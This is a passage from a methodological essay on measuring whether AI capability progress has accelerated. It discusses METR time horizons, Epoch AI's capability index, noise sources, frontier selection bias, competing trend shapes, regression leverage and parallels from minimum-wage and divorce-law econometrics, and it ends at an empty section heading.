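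Opus 4.6 also made progress appear to speed up that winter. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities continue to improve fast and get harder to measure.

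METR's statistical note of March 2026 sizes up the sources of error for recent models:

| Source | Possible effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the test | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The curve that relates task length to success | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Little change for most models; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

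The choice of tasks matters most, and repeating the test on the same tasks does not reduce its effect. METR gives each model six attempts at each task, which mostly averages out the luck of single attempts. More attempts would not correct for a task that happens to suit the model badly.

Tasks, like models, can be near-copies of each other. METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as four, which is also what the formula for the effective number gives if r is 0.2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also allows for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task.

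They also found another source of imprecision in their reanalysis. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. If a model's time horizon is in that range, a slight improvement can therefore lengthen it a great deal, and a small error in the model's measured success rate can greatly change the estimate. This may partly explain why the GPT-4 estimates, which were between 3 and 9 minutes, moved so much when METR changed the tasks.

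Having few tasks in some range of lengths can have a similar effect. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing grand conclusions about AI progress from only 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but none of those that took two to four hours. Because METR fitted its curve to both results, it estimated the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

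Since the models take the same tasks, part of this noise cancels in comparisons between them. In its note on the method's limits, METR says that the error bars for such comparisons are a bit smaller than those for single models. METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It is more confident in the long-run trend, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude and a factor of two is small by comparison. Two successive models from one company, however, may differ by only a factor of two.

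### Luck in training

Training the same model twice produces slightly different models, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both.

Random variation between runs is small in the long first stage of training. *PolyPythias (2025)* compared 50 small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, and they developed very consistently, apart from a few outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior (2026)*, three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that scatter corresponds to about a tenth of an ECI point.

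Averaging over many tasks is part of the reason for such small numbers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training (2025)* took one model at 90% of its training and finished it three times with different data. The average scores were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, but on one test of common sense the results ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. (The three models also had nine-tenths of their training in common, so this understates how far fully separate runs would differ.)

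Later stages of training can be much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building five more sets of training data because the scores did not improve. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The gap of 7.7 percentage points was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to explain. They calculated that, to compare two methods, they would need about 11 runs of each to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference and about 40 runs of each to detect a 3.2-point difference.

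On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, their scatter corresponds to a little over 2 ECI points. An index built from many benchmarks should show less scatter, since most of it came from a single group of logic questions. The result also looks more like an occasional bad run than ordinary scatter, and a large developer would probably notice a bad run and repeat it before releasing anything.

None of these experiments used models near frontier size, because hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice. If large first-stage runs behave like small ones, though, seeds explain only a small part of a 2-point scatter. Most of the rest would come from decisions such as how large to make a model, what to train it on and when to stop. These decisions complicate the use of the formula because models built on the same base model share them, which is a reason to expect r to be high within a cohort.

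### Counting only the record-setters

The frontier rule tends to favour lucky models as well as good ones. METR notes, in discussing its longest tasks, that extreme values in noisy data are likely to be exaggerated. If three models have the same ability and each score has a random error of 2 points, the best score will be 1.7 points too high on average. With ten such models, it will be 3.1 points too high on average.

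A constant exaggeration raises the whole line without changing its slope. But the exaggeration grows with the number of models, which has risen over the years. If the field goes from three contenders to ten within a year, the frontier rises by 1.4 points even if no model improves, and an analyst who expects growth of 14 points a year will see about 15. This bias is small for a long trend, but it is more serious for a slope ratio if the number of contenders rose at about the time of the suspected acceleration.

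Luck in training is a milder problem here than luck in testing. If a developer trains five candidates and releases the best one, the released model really is better, even if the gain came from more attempts and not from better methods. A model that scored well because it happened to get favourable questions is no more capable, and should on average score lower on new questions.

The distortion is greatest at the newest end of the line. A new model that scores high by luck sets a record and immediately tilts the line upward, while one that scores low by luck may fail to beat its predecessor and so be left out of the fit. If a developer gains 14 points a year and releases a model every three months, about one new model in nine would score below the one before it through bad luck alone (again with errors of 2 points). With monthly releases, it would be about one in three. An analyst can check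 for this distortion by refitting the line with all of the developer's flagship models, including those that set no record. The refit should still exclude small, cheap models.

Sometimes the tester chooses which models get measured. METR cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited and it prioritizes evaluations that bear on risk. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models with no time horizon. With so few recent data points, leaving out a model can affect the estimated growth rate as much as measuring one badly.

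### A simulated doubling

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a doubling in the speed of progress could be detected, using simulated data so that they knew the right answer. They generated about 600 models over ten years, with capabilities that rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then at a multiple of the earlier rate. They added random errors of about 0.05 units, a little over one ECI point, and simulated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. From the resulting scores they estimated an index, picked out the frontier models and used a program to find the best-fitting breakpoint. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

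With normal noise and every model accelerating, the procedure detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

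The procedure also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues gave it data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that growth has doubled at 10%, and the procedure always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, that chance rises to only about 23%. If the analyst had started at 50%, it would rise to 72%. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence should then confirm or refute.

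On the real scores, the procedure also placed the change in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. The best-known acceleration in the record therefore fell just short of the threshold of 2 for counting as an acceleration.

The estimate of two to three months depends heavily on how many models are released. Six hundred models over ten years is 15 every three months. If all 15 counted, the slope formula would give the new growth rate an error of about 4 points a year, small enough to tell 26 points a year from 13. The frontier rule would leave fewer models and therefore a larger error. A single developer that releases a model every two months, with a scatter of 2 points, would need five models over eight months to get a similar error.

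The simulation also assumes that each model's error is independent of the others, but real models arrive in cohorts that may share errors. If the 15 models belonged to two cohorts three months apart, each with a shared error of the same 1.2 points, the error of the growth rate would be at least 6.8 points a year, and adding models to the cohorts could not reduce it. The simulation also draws errors from a normal distribution. One test found the real residuals compatible with that, but three others rejected it. If the real data contain more extreme cases than a normal distribution would produce, as the occasional failed training run would suggest, a single odd model at the end of the line will look like an acceleration more often than in the simulation.

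## Choosing the shape of the trend

An analyst who says that progress has doubled in speed is describing the trend as a line that becomes twice as steep at some point. A line with a single jump or a smooth curve may fit the same scores about as well, and the forecast can depend heavily on which shape the analyst picks.

### Seven shapes for eight models

Suppose a developer releases a new best model every three months, and the first eight score 130, 132, 135, 138, 143, 148, 149 and 155. The developer adopted a new training method between the fourth and fifth models, so the analyst puts the breakpoint there. In the equations below, t is the date in years. S is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it. R is 0 before the breakpoint and the number of years since the breakpoint after it. The other letters are free parameters, which the analyst adjusts to fit the shape to the scores.

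| Shape | Equation for the index | Free parameters | Typical miss (points) | Forecast a year after the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | 2 | 1.3 | 168 |
| Line with a jump | a + bt + jS | 3 | 1.2 | 166 |
| Line with a change of slope | a + bt + dR | 3 | 1.2 | 171 |
| Jump and change of slope | a + bt + jS + dR | 4 | 1.1 | 169 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | 3 | 1.2 | 176 |
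| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | 3 | 1.2 | 176 |
| S-curve | a + h / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | 4 | 1.2 | 163 |

Estimating the breakpoint from the scores adds one parameter to each of the second, third and fourth rows. The typical miss is the scatter, s, from the slope formula, except that the divisor is now the number of models minus the number of free parameters.

All seven shapes fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The last model scored 155, and the developer will gain 8 points next year if the S-curve is right or 21 if the exponential is. The S-curve never gets past 166. The exponential and the hyperbola give similar forecasts for now, but the fitted hyperbola goes to infinity about seven years after the last model.

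The slope ratio also depends on the shape. It is 1 for the line with a jump, because growth returns to its old rate afterwards, 1.3 with a change of slope, and 1.4 with both. The exponential has no break separating an earlier slope from a later one, since growth climbs steadily from 11 points a year at the first model to 18 at the last. An analyst who takes that curve as the normal path will regard a developer that speeds up by 60% as exactly on schedule, so the choice of curve can also absorb a speedup.

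Whether a trend is called exponential or linear also depends on the scale. METR's trend is exponential in hours of task length, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. Analysts usually use the logarithmic scale when they compare it with the ECI. To check for a bend, one can fit the straight line from different starting dates, since a straight trend would give roughly the same slope each time. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the line bends upward. Some of the bend may come from the scale, because between 2023 and the end of 2024 the task length that the best models could handle rose through most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

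### A corner in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a change in the ECI's growth rate. It used 149 models from the previous four years, 17 of which had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible breakpoints, it fitted two lines that met there, then kept the breakpoint with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

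Two connected lines always fit at least as closely as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two scores that reward a close fit and penalize each free parameter. Lower scores are better. One line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, while two lines scored 43.6 and 47.0. The AIC difference amounts to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of two lines. (For the invented series, by contrast, all seven shapes have AIC scores within 2 points of each other.) The 13-to-1 odds slightly overstate the case for two lines, because both scores count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, and searching thousands of possible dates makes a close fit by chance more likely than that penalty allows for.

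Epoch AI also randomly resampled the dataset many times and repeated the search. The two-line fit had a lower AIC than the single line in 90% of the resampled datasets. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. So the evidence for some acceleration was fairly good, but the size and date of that acceleration were much less certain.

The study compared only two shapes. It did not try a smooth exponential, which Epoch AI left for later work. It also could not have found a jump, because the two lines had to meet.

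### Testing a shape on models it has not seen

Held-out prediction is a more demanding test than closeness of fit. The analyst hides some of the models, fits each shape to the rest, and measures the error in each shape's predictions for the hidden models. For a trend over time, the hidden models should be the latest ones. If the analyst hid models at random, most would fall between earlier and later models used in the fit, and a curve can predict models in between well but still forecast badly.

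Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test in April. For the ECI, it fitted a curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's forecasts with later results. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the end of the data. Its main measure was the average forecast error over the six months after each cut-off.

The report compared eight curves by fitting them to four measures of capability. Three of the curves used straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a line with at most one breakpoint, which a program chose. The other five were smooth: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that gives models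 five attempts and no outside tools.

It also chose the data points in four ways, in case the choice was driving the result:

- models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records, so that a period with frequent releases does not look like faster progress

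On the first three measures, progress had sped up however Epoch AI chose the points. The separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast. But when Epoch AI repeated the ranking with single models or short stretches of data left out, several of the upward-bending curves sometimes came first, so it declined to name a precise growth rate.

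A single line best predicted scores on WeirdML. Developers may not have aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under WeirdML's tight limits. If so, the acceleration on the other three measures is real but limited to what developers trained for. Those measures focus heavily on maths and programming, where this kind of training works well because a computer can check the answers. But WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed a real change.

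None of the eight curves levels off gradually, and Epoch AI let the smooth ones bend upward but not downward. The comparison could therefore distinguish steady growth from acceleration, but the straight line would most likely have ranked first if growth had gradually slowed.

### When only two models follow the break

Held-out prediction works poorly just after a trend changes, when people most want an answer. For example, in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, only two reasoning models had set a record on the ECI by the end of 2024, o1-mini in September and o1 in December. A line through those two rises 23 points a year and predicts 153.7 for 10 June 2025, while a single line through all seven record-setters since GPT-4 predicts 140.8. OpenAI's o3-pro set a new record that day with a score of 147.5. The first forecast was 6 points too high and the second 7 too low, so the test could not show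 which shape was better.

By 10 June 2025, six months later, five reasoning models had set records, counting o3-pro. A line fitted to those five predicts a score of 155.5 for 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 Pro came out and scored 155.1. The single line, refitted to all ten record-setters up to the same June date, predicts 151.6. The separate line for reasoning models now clearly predicts better, but this became evident only about fifteen months after the first of them appeared.

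The first test can mislead because a line through two models reflects all the error in their scores. If each score is off by 2 points and the models are three months apart, a forecast for six months after the second model has an error of about 7 points. A single line also uses older models, so it is steadier and can do better on the test for a while even after growth has changed.

Running the test from many cut-off dates helps less than it seems to, because successive forecasts share most of their training data and the same hidden model appears in several of them. One surprising release can therefore improve or worsen a shape's results many times. The analyst also still knows what happened after the cut-off, even when the scores are hidden. Epoch AI's analysts knew in April 2026 that reasoning models had been a success, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate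 line to them.

A forecast published in advance avoids that problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. But that measurement alone was not enough to determine how fast horizons were doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November, so Opus 4.6 would be expected to reach 6.9 hours if the doubling time were 196 days and 9.4 hours if it were 89 days. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 contains both values.

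### A jump, a bend, or both

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI again fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model, which gave the rates of 14 and 6 points a year. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones that it named, and the rest as non-reasoning.

The December study put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That differs from this result mostly because the two fits use different shapes. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line. A fit whose lines must meet can't include that jump, so it has to bend early enough for the steeper line to gain those 5 points. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other line in February 2024. An early bend and a later jump with a bend therefore describe much the same scores.

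The figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus, the next model in the table to set a record, scored 126.5. Over the following twelve months the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. The average also depends heavily on GPT-4. Without it, the other nine models give almost 11 points a year. Reasoning models would then have brought a jump in scores and a modest increase in growth, from 11 to 14 points a year, instead of a doubling.

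One reason to keep GPT-4 is that the December study, which went back to 2021, also found slow growth before 2024. But GPT-4's score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way, and the models from before 2023 have few benchmark results. The end of the non-reasoning line is also doubtful, because two of its last three models are versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google built to be fast and cheap. Epoch AI itself warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

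### An S-curve that levelled off too soon

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-curve with three free parameters to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had dismissed S-curves, arguing that any inflection was far in the future.

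Their S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison favors the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of minutes. When errors are measured in minutes, the models with the longest horizons determine nearly all of the fit. A 50% error adds about 7 to the total squared error for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, and about 7,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes. The S-curve therefore mostly describes a few models from 2025, whose horizons happened to rise by a fairly steady number of minutes per month.

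Later models can test the S-curve. An S-curve that starts from zero, as this one does, reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, which here is June 2025. The best horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, in April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, in July, so the ceiling should be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the paper, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. This is evidence against the S-curve but doesn't rule it out, because the interval for that estimate started at 110 minutes.

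Opus 4.6 is a stronger test. METR measured it on the new set of tasks, which raised some models' horizons, by as much as 55% for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% as well puts it at a little over 5 hours. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is slightly above that, so horizons did not level off as the simple S-curve implied.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful version, in which a model's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base model's curve had its inflection in November 2024, and the reasoning curve's was projected for June 2026. The product can grow roughly exponentially for a long time because one technology speeds up as the other levels off. This version's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so Opus 4.6's horizon is not evidence against it.

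The evidence since July is thin, but it does not suggest a plateau on METR's kind of task. In November, METR added tasks far longer than its old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models did worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These data cannot confirm the two-part curve because they come from different tasks and use a stricter success rate, but they suggest that the shape of the trend may differ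 between benchmark tasks and everyday research.

METR also objects to S-curves more generally, because the left half of one looks like an exponential. Until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling by a huge amount. That makes a fitted plateau a poor forecast, but it also means that the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence that one isn't near. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they have a point, even though their first inflection date was wrong. If growth has depended on new methods arriving as gains from old ones levelled off, extending the exponential assumes that another new method will arrive in time.

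### Fixing the shapes in advance

An analyst can limit the damage by listing the candidate shapes before the new scores come in. The list should include a single line, a jump, a change of slope, a jump with a change of slope, at least one smooth upward curve and at least one curve that levels off. The breakpoints should come from events that the analyst can date without looking at the scores, such as a new base model or a change of training method. Developers may have made such changes at different times, so a date that suits one company may not suit another. The list should also state which models count and how far ahead to forecast.

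The next step is to report the growth rates, the slope ratio and the forecast under every shape on the list, including those that fit a little worse. For the eight invented models, it would be fair to report that growth may not have changed or may have risen by about 40%, and that next year's best score could be from 163 to 176, before allowing for the error in each forecast. Publishing only the result for the change of slope, a ratio of 1.3, would hide most of that uncertainty.

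The analyst should also say in advance which results would favor one shape over another. In the invented series, the jump and the change of slope predict these scores for the next four models:

| Months after the last model | Jump | Change of slope | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156.8 | 158.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 160.0 | 162.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 163.2 | 167.0 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 166.4 | 171.1 | 4.8 |

The analyst will learn almost nothing from the first new model, because the gap between the two forecasts is not much larger than the ordinary scatter. Even after a year, the gap is only about twice the standard error of either forecast, so a single model would be only suggestive. Three or four models spread over the year would be much better, because after a jump they would all lie on a line with the old slope, but after a change of slope each would be further above that line than the one before.

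Models from just before and just after the breakpoint together show how large any jump was. It also helps if the developer keeps releasing models made by the old method, since these show where the old trend would have gone, as the last non-reasoning models did in Epoch AI's comparison.

Data from unreleased models can show the shape of a trend sooner than waiting for new releases. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with Claude Mythos Preview being a one-off step and growth otherwise staying the same. METR's assessment added newer internal models, and thezvi thinks their scores ruled this out.

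## How a fitted common trend absorbs the change

Whatever shape an analyst chooses for the common trend, the fit uses all the scores, including those that suggested a change. If a developer has sped up, its scores therefore raise the fitted trend, and its newest models appear only slightly above it. The share of the change absorbed this way is easy to calculate and is often more than half.

### A model that helps to draw its own line

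Suppose a developer releases five models at six-month intervals. The first four lie exactly on a straight line, and the fifth scores 6 points above it. A line fitted to all five has to pass somewhere between the old trend and the new score. Its height at any model's date is a weighted average:

height of the line = h × the model's own score + (1 − h) × the forecast from the other models

Subtracting this from the model's score gives the residual:

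residual = (1 − h) × (score − forecast)

The weight h is the model's leverage, the share of its own departure that the line takes up. For a straight line,

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where n is the number of models and the dates mean the same as in the formula for the error of a slope. If we number the five dates from −2 to 2, the squares add up to 10, and the last model's leverage is 1/5 + 4/10, or 0.6. The line takes up 3.6 of the 6 points and leaves a residual of 2.4.

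| Model | Distance from the line through the first four | Distance from the line through all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 5 | +6 | +2.4 |

The fourth model was exactly on trend, but it is now as far below the fitted line as the fifth is above it. The slope is also 2.4 points a year higher over the whole period, so part of the jump at the end now appears as slightly faster growth from the beginning.

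Leverage is highest at the two ends of a line, which is a problem because the newest model is usually the one in question. A line fitted to only two models passes through both, so each has a leverage of 1. With evenly spaced models, the last one has a leverage of 0.83 if there are three models, 0.42 if there are eight, and 0.19 if there are twenty. The leverages sum to the number of free parameters in the trend, so a more flexible trend absorbs more of the change.

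The jump also increases the scatter that the analyst judges it against. The first four models had no scatter, but the squared residuals in the right-hand column add up to 14.4. That gives a typical scatter of 2.2 points, so a residual of 2.4 looks ordinary.

Leaving the fifth model out of the fit shows its full departure from the trend and stops it from inflating the estimated scatter. But if the scatter is already known from other models, leaving the fifth model out does not strengthen the evidence. With a known scatter of 2 points, a forecast from the other four models has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 6-point departure is 1.9 standard errors. Fitting all five models shrinks the departure to a residual of 2.4 points, but the residual's standard error is 1.3 points, so it is also 1.9 standard errors.

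Leaving out one model is not enough if another version of it stays in the fit. Suppose the developer releases a second version of the fifth model on the same day, also 6 points above the old trend. With both in the fit, each has a residual of 1.5. If the analyst drops one, the other still raises the fitted line, and the dropped model appears to be 2.4 points above it. The analyst has to drop both to recover the 6 points. METR's chart of Anthropic's models may contain such pairs. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models on the chart share dates with public ones, and took each pair to be two versions of the same base model.

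### One line across a change of pace

Absorption does not require an odd model at the end. Take a developer that gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, with many models spread evenly over both. If u is the time in years since the change, and the index starts at zero, then

index = 10 + 15u + 5|u|

where |u| is u without its sign. The last term is the bend. It is the same on both sides of the change, so it adds nothing to the slope of a straight line, which comes out at 15 points a year. The newest model scores 30. That is 10 points above the old trend but only 2.5 above the fitted line. (With five models instead of many, it is 2.)

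In general, if q is the share of the record that comes after the change, the newest model keeps only (1 − q)² of its departure from the old trend. The slope of the line has meanwhile moved 3q² − 2q³ of the way from the old rate to the new one. If the analyst refits the line as the faster growth continues, these are the results:

| Years since growth doubled | Newest model above the old trend | Slope of the refitted line | Newest model above the refitted line |
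|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 18.4 | 1.9 |

The newest model never gets more than 2.5 points above the refitted line, however long the developer keeps up its new pace. An analyst who checks whether each new release is above the trend, and updates the trend each time, could completely miss a permanent doubling of the pace. The residuals still show the high-low-high pattern of a bend, but with 2 points of scatter it takes a fair number of models to detect it.

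An analyst who fits two lines can still make a milder version of this error by placing the breakpoint too late. Suppose a developer's growth doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, and the last quarter of the baseline period came after the change. The fitted baseline slope would be 17.3 points a year instead of 15, and the slope ratio would be 1.7 instead of 2.

### The same trouble in economics

Economists have argued about this problem since the 1990s because they often estimate a law's effect by comparing states that adopted it with states that did not. States differ in their long-run prospects, and a state whose economy was already slowing might raise its minimum wage. Many studies therefore fit a separate straight-line trend to each state and count only departures from that trend as effects of the law. Addison et al. (2015) describe such state or county trends as a way to control for differences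 in the underlying growth of low-wage employment.

The control works badly if the law acts gradually. Meer and West (2013) argued in *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment Dynamics* that a minimum wage should show up in the growth of employment more than in its level, and ran a simulation in which state trends shrank the measured effect. Suppose a law lowers a state's employment growth by one point a year, and an analyst has annual figures for the five years before it and the five years after. Employment ends up 5 points below its old path, and averages 3 points below it over the later years. Comparing the two periods without a trend gives an estimate of 3 points. Adding a state trend cuts the estimate to half a point, because the fitted trend tilts downward and absorbs most of the loss.

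In a later version, Meer and West (2015) used three sets of administrative data and found that minimum wages reduced job growth over several years. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, had argued in reply to the first version (CEPR (2013)) that the effects were implausibly large for the workforce as a whole. The same approach found no effect on job growth for teenagers and fast-food workers, whom a minimum wage should affect most. Some other factor that moved along with minimum wages was probably driving the result.

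This objection is the main reason to include separate trends, and it applies to AI too. If one developer was already growing at 15 points a year and another at 12, the gap between them widens by 3 points every year even if nothing changes at either. An analyst who ignores this difference will eventually mistake it for an effect. Including separate trends prevents that mistake, but it also hides any effect that looks like a trend.

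Research on divorce shows that the error can also go the other way. From the late 1960s, many American states let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. Leora Friedberg reported in 1998 that a simple comparison showed almost no effect on divorce rates. When she included state trends, the reform seemed to add more than 0.4 divorces per 1,000 people a year, against an average of 4.6. Wolfers (2006), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, allowed the effect to change with the years since the reform, and found that divorces rose sharply and then largely fell back within a decade.

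Fitting a trend can make such a spike look like a permanent rise. Suppose a state's divorce rate is flat for three years, jumps by 1 when the law changes, and then falls by 0.1 a year until the rise has gone. An analyst who fits one trend and one permanent step gets a downward trend of about 0.1 a year for the whole record. To fit the flat early years as well, the step has to be 1.2, more than twice the true average effect of 0.5. An analyst of AI models could make the same mistake if a new training method brought a burst of gains that then wore off.

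A possible remedy is to let the effect take any course over time, but Lee and Solon warn in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates* that this makes the effect harder to separate from everything else, especially when each state also has its own trend. They found Wolfers' results extremely sensitive to the estimation method and concluded that the effect of the laws remains unclear. Those studies had decades of figures for dozens of states. With eight models from one developer, an analyst who wants a separate trend and a gradual effect has only the models from before the change to tell them apart.

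### Other developers as the comparison

Instead of extending a developer's own past, an analyst can ask how other developers did over the same months. If one goes from 15 to 30 points a year while the rest go from 15 to 25, the comparison gives

(30 − 15) − (25 − 15) = 5 points a year

The developer sped up by 15 points in total, which was 5 points more than its rivals. If the shared 10 points came from easier tests, 5 is the better estimate of real acceleration. But if every developer gained those 10 points because AI had begun to help its researchers, the comparison with rivals leaves out two-thirds of the acceleration the analyst wanted to measure.

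The common trend absorbs more of the change if it includes the developer under study. With three rivals, the average increase over all four developers is 11.25 points a year, which the developer exceeds by only 3.75. This is leverage again, since the developer supplies a quarter of the average it is compared with.

Many analysts use date effects for this purpose. A date effect is a constant that the fit adds to every model of a given month or cohort, so it compares those models only with each other. Suppose the four models of a cohort lie 10, 8, 7 and 7 points above the earlier trend. The date effect absorbs their average of 8 and leaves remainders of +2, 0, −1 and −1. If all four models had been 8 points worse, the date effect would have been 0 and the remainders the same. The fit always makes the remainders add up to zero, so they would not show the 8-point gain even if the cohort had more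 models. In a cohort of one model, the remainder is always zero. The same ambiguity arises when a general gain in ability could also be explained by an easier set of tests.

The choice of baseline also matters when developers speed up at different times. In an invented example, developer X's growth doubles from 8 to 16 points a year after year 1, and developer Y's doubles from 10 to 20 points a year after year 2.

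| Year | X | Y | Best score | Gain in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 100 | 102 | |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 8 |
| 2 | 126 | 120 | 126 | 16 |
| 3 | 142 | 140 | 142 | 16 |
| 4 | 158 | 160 | 160 | 18 |
| 5 | 174 | 180 | 180 | 20 |

If the analyst takes the second year as the baseline, X's rate is 16 before and after Y's change, and the comparison correctly finds that Y sped up by 10 points a year. With the first year as the baseline, X has sped up by 8 in the meantime, and the comparison finds only 2. (METR's own estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).)

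The doubling of Y's growth is also hard to see in the column of best scores, but for a different reason. The frontier's growth doesn't change when Y speeds up, because X is still ahead. It rises only when Y takes the lead halfway through the fourth year, and then by a quarter, from 16 to 20.

The frontier, meaning the best score in the industry, can also steepen without any developer speeding up. If one developer starts at 130 and gains 10 points a year, and another starts at 120 and gains 20, they draw level after a year and the second then leads. The frontier rises by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, which gives a slope ratio of 2.

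Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold at an annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even if each company had kept growing at its usual rate. This shift explains only part of the acceleration, because Anthropic's own growth rate also rose steeply in the first three months of 2026.

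### One break for each developer

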